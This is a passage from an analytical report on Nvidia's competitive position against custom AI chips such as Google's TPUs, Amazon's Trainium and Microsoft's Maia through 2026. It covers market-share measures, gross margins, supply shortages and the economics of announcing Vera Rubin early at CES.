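Google announced its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, in April 2025 and opened it to cloud customers late that year. With eight-bit numbers, one Ironwood chip does about 4.6 petaflops, roughly as much as an original Blackwell GPU. Google can link 9,216 of the chips into a group called a pod. Each chip in a pod has direct links to a few neighbors, and messages to distant chips pass through others. Nvidia's NVLink switches connect only 72 GPUs, but each GPU can reach any other at full speed, which suits mixture-of-experts models. Google's arrangement is cheaper to extend to thousands of chips.

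Ironwood soon had a very large outside customer. On 23 October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars to use up to one million TPUs, and said it expected more than a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. A million chips is far above any break-even volume in the example above, but that figure was a maximum. The order was also not quite the choice of an independent buyer, because Google is one of Anthropic's investors. Anthropic was also the main user of Amazon's Trainium chips, and in November it agreed to buy computing capacity from Microsoft based on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with Nvidia investing in Anthropic as part of the arrangement.

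On 18 November Google released Gemini 3, a leading model trained on TPUs. Six days later The Information reported that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027, and that it might rent some from Google's cloud in 2026. According to the same report, some Google Cloud executives thought that selling TPUs this way could win business worth as much as 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Until then Google had mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centers. Selling them for use in other companies' data centers would make it more like a merchant chip seller.

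Nvidia's shares closed 2.6% lower on 25 November. The same day, the company made an unusual public reply on X. It said it was delighted by Google's success and still supplied Google, but that it was "a generation ahead of the industry" and offered more versatility than ASICs. The post also cited "fungibility", meaning that an owner can easily move a GPU from one job to another or rent it to a different customer. This is an advantage for a cloud company whose customers run many kinds of programs, but it matters less to Google or Meta, which can keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy with their own work.

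At that point Meta had made no public commitment. The day after Huang's speech, Hoffman listed Meta among the companies that had adopted TPUs, although reports had described only talks. In *Wall Street's key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's speech*, Kawa quotes Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore, who referred more cautiously to "competitive noise exiting 2025 around broader TPU traction".

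Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, launched its Trainium3 chip on 2 December 2025. Each chip is slower than Ironwood, but Amazon links up to 144 of them in one system. Anthropic was already using several hundred thousand chips from the previous generation.

Microsoft announced the delayed Maia 200 on 26 January 2026, three weeks after CES. The company designed the chip for running models and said it gave 30% more performance per dollar than its newest existing hardware. Microsoft also claimed that Maia 200 was three times as fast as Trainium3 with four-bit numbers. That comparison favors Maia because Trainium3 runs no faster with four-bit numbers than with longer ones.

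| Custom accelerator | Launch | Speed with eight-bit numbers | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 4.6 petaflops | 192 GB | 7.4 TB per second |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 petaflops | 144 GB | 4.9 TB per second |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | About 5 petaflops | 216 GB | 7 TB per second |

These are the companies' own figures. Nvidia was promising 288 GB of memory and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a Rubin GPU, and none of the three custom chips came close to those specifications. But their owners paid no Nvidia margin on them, and the chips were available or about to be, while Rubin was due in the second half of the year.

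### Six chips designed together

At CES, Nvidia responded to custom chips with what it calls "extreme codesign". Huang said that Nvidia normally tries to change only one or two chips in a new generation, but that it had redesigned all six this time because the number of transistors on a chip no longer grows fast enough to deliver the gains customers expect. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, so most of the promised improvement has to come from something other than added transistors.

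Suppose one step of a model takes 10 milliseconds, of which the GPUs spend six on arithmetic and four exchanging results. A GPU that calculates three times as fast cuts the arithmetic to two milliseconds, but the exchange still takes four, so the whole step takes six milliseconds and is only 1.7 times as fast. As the arithmetic gets faster, the exchange takes up a larger share of each step. If the designers also double the speed of the links, the step takes four milliseconds and is 2.5 times as fast as the original.

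Nvidia argues from this that a rival improving one chip at a time will fall further behind with each generation. Moore also relayed management's claim that Nvidia has a supply advantage because no other chip company buys as much memory directly.

JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur saw some truth in the codesign argument, according to Kawa, but took the growing volumes of custom chips as a sign that they lower hyperscalers' total cost of ownership. In his words, "AI ASICs continue to gain traction and capture share" despite Nvidia's lead in pure performance. Nvidia's machines can be the fastest and yet cost a hyperscaler more for a given amount of work. In the break-even example, a chip with half the performance still saved money in every row.

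Companies also buy more custom chips when they can't get enough GPUs or want to bargain with Nvidia, which weakens Sur's inference. Rising volumes are better evidence of lower costs when buyers can get all the GPUs they want than during a shortage.

Nvidia's description of its rivals also fits Google badly. Google designs an Arm-based CPU called Axion, the optical switches that connect its TPUs, and the TPU compiler. It also builds the data centers and trains the models. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described its product much as Nvidia describes its own, telling investors in October 2026, "we are selling much more than just a chip". Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, reports that he was referring to systems that combine hardware, software and optical networking. Amazon also makes its own CPUs and networking cards.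 Nvidia's description better fits a company that designs a single accelerator and has to buy the rest, as a newcomer would.

Codesign also commits Nvidia to a demanding schedule, because a delay or fault in any of the six new chips may hold up the whole rack.

### Customers that are also competitors

Nvidia's CES press release included endorsements of Rubin from Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and AWS chief executive Matt Garman. It also listed AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the first cloud providers that would offer Vera Rubin in 2026. Microsoft planned to install hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin "Superchips", each combining a Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs. Three weeks after the press release, Microsoft announced Maia 200, an AI chip it had designed itself.

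A hyperscaler can design its own chips and still endorse Nvidia's because it uses accelerators in two ways. It runs its own services on them, such as Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, and can choose the cheapest chip for these because it controls the software. It also rents accelerators to outside customers, many of whom have years of programs written for CUDA and want Nvidia's chips specifically. A cloud company that did not offer them would lose these customers to a rival. Pichai's endorsement reflects this. He wrote of "substantial customer demand" for Nvidia's GPUs on Google Cloud, and did not say that Google would use Rubin to train Gemini. Garman praised the "choice and flexibility" that Rubin would give AWS customers.

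A custom chip therefore takes business from Nvidia first inside the company that owns it. When Google moves a workload from GPUs to TPUs, Nvidia loses a sale, though outsiders can't see it. Nvidia may also miss a sale to another customer when Google rents TPUs to Anthropic. Google can still buy more GPUs in total if its cloud is growing fast enough.

In December 2025 Amazon announced that Trainium4, its next accelerator, would support NVLink Fusion, a program through which Nvidia supplies its fast links for other companies' chips. Nvidia would then earn some revenue from racks of Amazon's accelerators. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) also listed Nvidia among the customers that had signed new agreements with AWS.

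In the third quarter of 2025 Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic, one of the largest users of Amazon's chips. As with OpenAI's order from AMD, this financial tie makes the purchases weaker evidence of the chips' quality.

### What Google and Amazon had sold by late 2026

In April 2026 Google introduced its eighth generation of TPUs as two separate chips, the TPU 8t for training large models and the TPU 8i for running them with little delay. On 9 November it announced two more, the TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, which according to Vahdat made four new TPU systems that year. The Russian site ServerNews summarizes their purposes in *Google представила ИИ-ускорители TPU 8tx и TPU 8i Max* (2026).

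The 8tx is for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the machine works on it. Kitson explains that Google added an AMD processor to make this possible and expects to sell the system to government agencies and companies in heavily regulated industries. The 8i Max joins two TPU chips and has more memory, for tasks that require a model to take in a very large amount of text or code at once. Both are modified versions of existing chips, and Google plans to launch them in 2027. Google used to release a new TPU about every two years, so it too has moved to a faster schedule. Like Nvidia at CES, it announced these products well before customers could get them.

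The bigger change was in how Google offers TPUs. At an investor conference in September, Kurian said Google rents them in its own cloud, sells them directly for customers' data centers, and sells them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Google first counted TPU sales in its cloud revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2026, so at the time of CES it had a large business renting TPUs but had not yet booked any revenue from selling them.

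By the third quarter, TPU system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to Haranas. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion. Google did not report TPU system revenue separately, and Kurian said the vast majority of the revenue came from its ordinary cloud platform. He said there were more than 100 significant TPU customers, but less than two weeks later Vahdat wrote of "nearly 100".

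TPU customers now include Oracle, Meta and Apple, as Kitson reports, so the talks that unsettled investors in November 2025 did lead to a deal. Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its own cloud from 2027, which would make it the first competing hyperscaler to do so. According to regulatory filings, Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031, or at most $37.5 billion a year on average. None of this is revenue yet.

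Google has also approached "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that mostly rent out Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has invested in several of them, and they have been among its most dependable buyers. In July, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) described the effort as taking direct aim at Nvidia's dominance. By October Google had an agreement with one infrastructure provider, Crux AI. A neocloud that adds TPUs gains a second supplier, but its customers may not want TPUs, since many chose the company for its GPUs.

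Kurian told the September conference that Google offered 2.7 times better prices for training and 80% better prices for running models. ServerNews, which reports these figures, doesn't say what they were compared with. In October he presented the price-performance of the 8t and 8i as an improvement on earlier TPUs, so the September figures probably don't measure an advantage over Nvidia. Buyers who have tried both companies' chips and have no financial ties to Google would provide better evidence on price. Meta and Apple fit that description better than Anthropic does, but neither has published its costs.

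Amazon is a year or more behind Google in selling chips for use outside its own cloud. It will start selling Trainium directly to customers in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Until then, customers can only rent the chips from AWS.

That rental business is already large. Amazon put its custom-chip business at a pace of $25 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). That total includes both Trainium and Graviton, an ordinary CPU that competes with Intel's and AMD's. Two other figures from Amazon's October earnings call, reported in Chinese in 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), also combine the two chips. Amazon said customers who used them saved more than $2 billion in the quarter, and that their spending commitments for the two chips had grown more than twentyfold in a year.

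Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the same call that owning the chip gave AWS "structural cost advantages" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). This supports JPMorgan's argument, although it comes from the company selling the chip. Jassy also said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which works out at roughly 2.3 million a year. He did not say how many were Trainium and how many came from Nvidia.

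### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Investment analysts expect Google's outside sales to grow very quickly from this small start. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to ServerNews. Evercore ISI, another investment bank, forecast TPU sales of $113 billion in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028*, 2026).

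| Forecast | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | TPU sales by Google | 3.2 gigawatts, $84 billion | 4.2 gigawatts, $108 billion |
| Evercore ISI | TPU sales to outside customers | $75 billion | $113 billion |
| Fubon Research | Ninth-generation TPUs, including Google's own | No figure | 12 to 15 million chips |

Google would have to sell TPUs at more than five times the rate forecast for late 2026 to reach Morgan Stanley's figure for 2027. Evercore's figure for 2028 is almost as large as all of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its current pace, and slightly less than the $115.8 billion Nvidia took in during one quarter of 2026. If the forecasts come true, Google's chip business will be very large but still much smaller than Nvidia's. It would also be less profitable, since Morgan Stanley assumed a gross margin of 30%, far below Nvidia's.

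The forecast that attracted the most attention came from Fubon, a Taiwanese research firm, which expects Google to deploy between 12 and 15 million ninth-generation TPUs in 2028. TechSpot reported the forecast in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), which it filed under rumors. Fubon expects Nvidia to ship 8.2 million data-center GPUs in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028. Google would therefore deploy more chips in 2028 than Nvidia ships at the top of Fubon's range, and slightly fewer at the bottom.

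Some accounts turned this production forecast into a sales forecast. The headline of MPAK (2026) is *Уже через два года Google может обойти Nvidia по количеству проданных ИИ-чипов* ("In just two years, Google could overtake Nvidia in the number of AI chips sold"). But Google uses many of its TPUs itself. Nvidia's figures imply about 400,000 accelerators per gigawatt for Rubin. At that rate, Morgan Stanley's figure of 4.2 gigawatts for outside buyers in 2028 would be about 1.7 million chips. A TPU may need less power than a Rubin GPU, so the true number could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher for outside buyers to take most of Fubon's total.

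Counting chips is also a poor way to compare computing power. MPAK calls the comparison very loose because the two companies' chips differ so much in design and in how customers get them. The ninth-generation TPU will have four large pieces of computing silicon, while a Rubin GPU has two, and nobody outside Google knows how fast the TPU will be.

Google may not be able to make that many. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports another forecast, in which Google's volume already triples by 2027. Kitson notes that customers have reserved all of Google's existing TPUs and that manufacturing capacity and memory are both short. Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC can meet the 2028 demand by itself and expect Google to turn to Intel. According to TechSpot, Intel has already won orders for millions of TPUs after Google tested its advanced packaging, the step that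 joins several pieces of silicon and memory into one chip. Google cannot easily switch between the two manufacturers, because a package designed for Intel's process does not fit TSMC's.

Fubon still expects Nvidia's shipments to grow by about half between 2026 and 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, therefore describes Google's expansion as "not necessarily a problem for Nvidia".

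## What Nvidia's estimated 80% share measures

The day after Huang's speech, Nusca (2026) wrote in Fortune's technology newsletter that Nvidia dominated advanced AI chips for data centers, with an "estimated global market share: 80%". *Nvidia rolls out its latest, greatest AI chip platform* gave no source for the estimate and did not specify whether it referred to money, chips or computing power. Nusca also named Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies putting pressure on Nvidia, but a share of sales could leave out the chips that these companies made for their own use.

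### One invented market, four shares

Suppose Nvidia sells six accelerators at $40,000 each, and Google builds four for itself at $10,000 each. Each Nvidia chip does twice as much work as a Google chip.

| What one counts | Nvidia | Google | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold on the open market | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Value | $240,000 | $40,000 | 86% |
| Computing power, in Google chips | 12 | 4 | 75% |
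| Number of chips | 6 | 4 | 60% |

All four shares are correct, and some can change without any change in production. If Nvidia sold the same six chips at half the price, its share by value would drop from 86% to 75%. If Google sold two of its four chips to another company, Nvidia's share of the open market by number would drop from 100% to 75%.

Nvidia's market share by value partly reflects how much it can charge. Its share by computing power is a better guide to how much of the world's AI work depends on its chips.

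### The sources of the 80% and 90% figures

Similar figures appeared throughout 2026. In February, the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) put Nvidia at "over 80% of the AI accelerator market". In August, Cailian Press's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* ("Nvidia's 'moat' under siege") (2026) gave about 90%. In November, Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) cited unnamed "industry estimates" of around 80%. None of the three explains what was counted, so the gap between 80% and 90% may come from different definitions of the market.

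Aigazine, a minor news site, described figures in which Nvidia had more than 80% of the market by the third quarter of 2025, and Intel and AMD together had less than a fifth. Those three shares account for the whole market, leaving no room for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Aigazine also described Intel as the former leader in "data centre processors", so the figures apparently include ordinary server CPUs. If so, they show how spending moved from CPUs to GPUs rather than how AI accelerators compete with each other.

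The research group Epoch AI publishes its numbers and its methods. It released a database of AI chip sales on 8 January 2026, three days after Huang's speech, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, including those the companies keep rather than sell.

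For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from computing products, which excludes most networking equipment. It splits this revenue among chip models using management's comments, then divides each part by an estimated price to get the number of chips. For Google, it estimates what the company pays Broadcom for TPUs. Amazon discloses less, and Epoch is least confident in its own figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

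To compare computing power, Epoch converts every chip into "H100-equivalents". It divides the chip's peak speed in dense eight-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The shares below come from adding up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The third quarter of 2025 was the last with complete data.

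| What one counts | Nvidia's share, July–September 2024 | Nvidia's share, July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, all five companies | 47% | 38% |
| Computing power, all five companies | 61% | 61% |
| Spending, all five companies | 80% | 77% |
| Spending, merchant chip sellers only (Nvidia, AMD and Huawei) | 88% | 87% |
| Spending, Nvidia and AMD only | 94% | 95% |

Any figure from 38% to 95% is therefore defensible for a single quarter just before CES. Fortune's 80% is close to Nvidia's share of all spending, including what Google and Amazon spent on their own chips. Cailian Press's 90% is closer to Nvidia's share among merchant chip sellers. These matches suggest that the press figures are shares of money, but they could be coincidental.

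Nvidia's share of spending was twice its share of chips because its chips cost much more. By Epoch's estimates, the average Nvidia accelerator cost about $38,000 in that quarter and the average TPU about $4,600. Nvidia's chips were faster, but its customers still paid nearly four times as much as Google for each H100-equivalent. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, and part is Google's own design work, which is not included in its payments to Broadcom.

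This way of valuing TPUs made sense while Google was their only direct buyer. Once outside companies buy TPUs, Epoch plans to use the average price that all customers pay. The switch will probably raise Google's share by value even if Google makes no more chips, and it matters more as outside demand grows. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it planned to buy TPUs too.

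Nvidia's share by number of chips fell from 47% to 38%, mostly because of the kinds of chips each company was making. Nvidia shipped slightly fewer accelerators in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but together they had almost three times as much computing power. Google and Amazon shipped many more chips, most of them much slower than Nvidia's newest. The dip in Nvidia's share of spending is too small to mean much, especially as Epoch assigned no cost to 250,000 older Amazon chips in the 2024 quarter.

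Epoch's estimates are rough, and most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. If Amazon shipped a third fewer chips than Epoch estimates, Nvidia's share by number in 2025 would be 41% instead of 38%. Epoch's total for Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025 was also about 15% below the three million that Huang disclosed, and correcting for that would raise the share to about 42%, still far below 80%.

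The H100-equivalent is also a measure of peak arithmetic, so it doesn't account for memory speed or the links between chips. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 4.6 times in a year when measured by its ability to run AI agents, compared with 2.6 times when measured in eight-bit arithmetic. A company's share could also differ between these two measures.

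Sales are also a poor guide to who owns the most computing power. Epoch AI found that Google had more at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs. Yet Google did not appear in a ranking of companies that sell accelerators.

### Whether the share fell in 2026

The press usually put Nvidia's share at around 80% in both November and January. This is weak evidence that the share held steady, because journalists often repeat a round number for years, and such a number would not reflect a drop of three or four points.

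In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Epoch's estimate for a year earlier was 780,000 TPUs with the computing power of 800,000 H100s, so Google was getting almost the same number of chips but 2.5 times the computing power.

The whole market was growing about as fast. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the market kept to that pace, TPUs made up roughly a fifth of the computing power sold in both quarters, and Google took little or no share from Nvidia by this measure.

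A comparison based on a single quarter can be misleading, however. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a comparison made three months earlier would have shown Google falling behind the market. Amazon or another company could also have gained share while Google's stayed level.

Nvidia may even have become stronger in inference, which means running trained models. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described the company's dominance as extending "deeper into inference".

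Nvidia's position in China got worse. Its share there was 34% by number of chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC, reported by Reuters and cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, 86% more. By July, Chinese suppliers had more than half of their home market, according to Levi Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

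These losses are poor evidence that buyers prefer other companies' products. The US government bans exports of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs to China, as Koh notes, so Chinese companies could not choose freely between Nvidia's best chips and Huawei's.

Nvidia's losses in China have a limited effect on a worldwide estimate of its share. MUFG estimates that China has 15% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. If China accounts for a similar part of the market, a fall of 30 percentage points in Nvidia's share there would lower its global share by only about 4.5 points.

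### Losing share while sales double

Even if Nvidia did lose share worldwide, its sales could still have risen very quickly. The relationship is simple:

growth in a seller's sales = growth of the market × (new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a market grows from $100 billion to $250 billion in a year, and the leading seller's share falls from 80% to 64%. Its sales still double, from $80 billion to $160 billion, while its rivals' combined sales increase 4.5-fold, from $20 billion to $90 billion.

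Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Blackwood (2026) calculated in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that this was 21% more than in the previous quarter and about 93% of the company's sales. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter.

This growth doesn't show whether Nvidia's share rose or fell. The market grew 2.5-fold in computing power, but spending normally grows more slowly because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Nvidia gained share by value if worldwide spending on accelerators doubled, but lost some if spending grew 2.5-fold. Nvidia's data-center revenue also includes networking equipment, so it doesn't measure accelerator sales alone.

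AMD's data-center revenue grew 97%, slightly less than Nvidia's, so by that measure AMD had not yet gained on Nvidia.

### What Nvidia can charge

Prices are a second test of competitive pressure. A company whose customers have good alternatives must eventually charge less or offer more for the same money, even if it keeps most of the market. Nvidia does not publish a price list for its data-center chips, but it does report its gross margin:

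gross margin = (revenue − cost of producing what was sold) ÷ revenue

In the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, which means it charged about four times what its products cost to make. Out of every $100 customers paid, about $25 covered production and $75 was left for research, other expenses, taxes and profit.

| Quarter ending | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
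| July 2026 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 74.8% |

Nvidia's margin rose by 1.4 percentage points during 2026, which suggests that rivals did not force it to cut prices sharply, unless production costs fell just as fast. The 0.2-point drop in the last quarter is too small to attribute to competition. Blackwood points out that rack-scale systems combine processors, memory and networking parts with different costs. Selling more of these systems can change the margin even if prices stay the same.

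A steady average can still hide discounts for the customers with the most bargaining power. Epoch AI's estimates assume that hyperscalers, which are also the companies with custom chips, pay less than the average customer. Nvidia can also compete without lowering its gross margin. Its investments in customers such as Anthropic and several neoclouds may act partly as discounts.

A high margin also gives other companies a reason to enter the market. Cailian Press puts Nvidia's margin about 20 percentage points above that of its nearest competitor, so a rival can undercut Nvidia and still earn a good profit. The same article cites Jon Peddie Research, which counted about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Most of these designs will probably never sell in large numbers, but Nvidia's margin helps explain why investors fund them. Nvidia could face little pressure on prices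 in 2026 but a great deal a few years later.

### How a shortage can hide pressure on prices

Suppose customers want to buy 10 million Nvidia accelerators at the current price, but the company can supply only 7 million. A rival then launches a good product and attracts 2 million of those orders. Nvidia has orders for 8 million chips and still sells all 7 million at full price. Its sales and margin don't change, although it has lost a fifth of its demand. It has to consider cutting prices only if rivals attract more than another million orders or its own production catches up with demand.

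Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated on 18 November 2026. Epoch AI describes the three main inputs, advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, as in tight supply since 2023. Cailian Press adds that cloud companies were building data centers faster than the supply of chips was growing.

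During a shortage, when every working accelerator sells, a company's market share depends heavily on how much advanced packaging and HBM it reserved in advance. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, by value, in 2025. Nvidia's 61% of computing power may reflect its contracts with TSMC and the memory makers as much as what customers would choose if every chip were immediately available.

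The shortage may end because customers run short of data-center sites, rather than because chip production rises. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts the company could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers would be able to install the chips on time. If sites become scarcer than chips, Nvidia and its rivals will have to compete for each one, and Nvidia's margin will become a much better measure of the competitive pressure it faces.

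## Why Nvidia announced in January

Nvidia could have given the same presentation at GTC ten weeks later, and no internal document explaining the choice of CES appears to be public. Huang gave an explanation on stage, and journalists and analysts have suggested others. Nvidia may have wanted to keep customers who were about to order from rivals, answer rumors that Rubin was late, or give suppliers and data-center builders time to prepare. It also had no new gaming GPU to present in its CES keynote. Several of these reasons could apply at once, but each must account for the January timing of the announcement, since the delivery date did not change.

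### Huang's explanation

Huang told the audience that "the amount of computing necessary for AI is skyrocketing," according to TechSpot's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin early* (2026). He said that "the race is on for AI", that everyone was trying to reach the next frontier, and that the pace of AI development was forcing the whole chip industry to move faster. According to Nvidia's account of the keynote, he added that a new model emerges every six months.

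These remarks refer to a race between AI developers, who are Nvidia's customers. Press reports about competition encouraged readers to mistake it for a race between chip companies.

Rising demand doesn't adequately explain why Nvidia presented Vera Rubin in January instead of at GTC in March, though it is a good reason to release a new platform every year. Huang had promised yearly releases in June 2024, and a presentation at GTC would have kept to that schedule. Bloomberg reported that he said "Demand is really high" at CES, but a company with more orders than it can fill has less need than most to advertise its next product.

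### Waiting for Nvidia or buying from a rival

A preannouncement is a public announcement of a product well before customers can get it. Its most obvious use is to persuade customers to wait for it.

Suppose a cloud company has enough money and electricity for one machine and is planning for the next 60 months. A rival's machine is available now and would earn 1.0 a month. Nvidia's next machine would earn 1.25 a month but isn't ready yet. Each costs 20. These numbers are invented.

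profit from buying the rival's machine now = 60 × 1.0 − 20 = 40

profit from waiting *d* months for Nvidia's = (60 − *d*) × 1.25 − 20 = 55 − 1.25*d*

The two are equal when *d* is 12, so waiting pays only if Nvidia delivers within a year.

| Nvidia delivers after | Months of use | Profit from waiting | Compared with buying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54 | 47.5 | 7.5 more |
| 12 months | 48 | 40 | Equal |
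| 18 months | 42 | 32.5 | 7.5 less |
| 24 months | 36 | 25 | 15 less |

In practice the company doesn't know when Nvidia will deliver. Suppose it considers six months and 24 months equally likely. Waiting is then worth 36.25 on average, so the company buys from the rival. If it believes the chance of delivery in six months is more than two in three, it waits. Nvidia can therefore win the order by making the earlier date more believable, without improving its machine or cutting its price.

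A promise alone would not achieve this, because a supplier that needed 24 months could also promise six. News that the chips have come back from the factory is better evidence, because a supplier in serious trouble could not truthfully report it.

The rival can respond by cutting its price. If the wait for Rubin is certain to be six months, the rival would have to charge less than 12.5 instead of 20. A believable date from Nvidia can therefore cost the rival money even when it keeps the customer.

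Nvidia had been promising Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026 since March 2025. At that point, the release was 15 to 21 months away, and the company in the example would have had no reason to wait. By CES, the whole release window was less than 12 months away. Customers may become willing to wait as a release date gets closer, which is a reason to repeat a date already announced.

However, competition explains the choice of CES over GTC only if some customers were close to ordering from a rival in January or February and learned something from the keynote. The largest buyers probably learned little, since AI firms were already testing the chips in Nvidia's labs. *NVIDIA CES 2026* (Bajarin, 2026), an analyst's account of Nvidia's question-and-answer sessions at the show, reports that the company's conversations with customers about Rubin were already about 2027. Smaller cloud companies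 had more to learn from the keynote, but their orders matter less.

The announcement's effect also depended on which rival a customer was considering. AMD had promised Helios for the same half-year as Rubin, so a customer choosing between those two had to wait either way. Google and Amazon already had chips to rent, and Nvidia could hope the announcement would delay orders for those. A customer with enough money and electricity for both machines would have bought both, because in the example each earns well over its cost.

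Competition probably shaped what Huang said, but he would have had the same reasons to say it in March. RTÉ notes that Nvidia still dominated training but faced far more competition in running models for the public, and that much of the speech was about how well Rubin would run them. When asked about Huawei and other Chinese competitors at one of the sessions Bajarin attended, Huang closed with a message to rivals in general: "I look forward to your competition. You're going to have to work hard."

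### The economics of preannouncements

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studied products that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Each buyer who joins an existing technology makes it more attractive to the next buyer. If the maker of a better but incompatible product says nothing until launch day, the old technology may already have so many users that nobody wants to be the first to leave. An earlier announcement persuades some buyers to wait, so the old technology gains fewer users before the launch and the new one has a better chance of replacing it.

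Such an announcement can do harm even when it is true. The buyers who wait are better off, but they leave the old technology's existing users with fewer compatible partners, and later buyers who would have preferred the old technology may find it in decline. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) use this point in *Vaporware* to answer Fisher and colleagues, who argued in defense of IBM, "Advance announcement of truthful information about products cannot be anticompetitive."

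AI accelerators have network effects because of their software. The more developers write for CUDA, the more useful an Nvidia GPU becomes. But Nvidia already has the large user base, so in Farrell and Saloner's model the company that gains from announcing early would more naturally be a challenger, such as AMD.

A model in *Vaporware* (1996), by US Federal Trade Commission economist Stephan Levy, fits Nvidia better. In it, two firms sell equally good products, but only one will release an upgrade, which is compatible with its original product. Buyers who know the upgrade is one period away all choose that firm's current product, and they pay more than it costs to make, because they expect the firm's network to grow. Similarly, news of Rubin might make a customer more willing to buy Blackwell, since programs written for one generation can carry over to the next.

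Levy then allows the firm to lie about the release date. This can produce "vaporware", the industry's word for announced products that arrive late or never. A firm that will be ready early tells the truth, but a slower firm can gain by promising the same early date if buyers initially think an early release is more likely than not. Buyers trust the firm less after it misses the date, and Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm "cashing in on its reputation".

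Choi and colleagues model when buyers should believe a firm's claims about the quality of a future product. A firm with only one product to sell always wants buyers to wait, so its claims are worthless to them. A firm that will have another product to sell later is harmed if it is caught lying. The harm is greatest for firms with strong research, because they are likely to have good products to announce next time. In the model, those firms tell the truth and weaker ones exaggerate. Buyers discount the claims but are still better off than they would be without announcements. Choi and colleagues also cite a study by Dranove and Gandal, which found that the preannouncement of DIVX, a rival video-disc format, slowed the adoption of DVD.

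Nvidia releases a platform every year and sells it to many of the same customers, so a false date for Rubin would have made the next date harder to believe. insideHPC lists on-time or early delivery among the company's hallmarks. Both models suggest that a seller in this position will usually announce honest dates and customers will usually believe them. Nvidia was less reliable about specifications, and it later cut Rubin's memory bandwidth.

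Companies can also aim announcements at competitors. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) models an established company that claims to have a new product in order to keep others out of its market. This can hurt consumers even if the company really has the product. GamesBeat attributed a similar motive to Nvidia, remarking that it surely meant to scare competitors.

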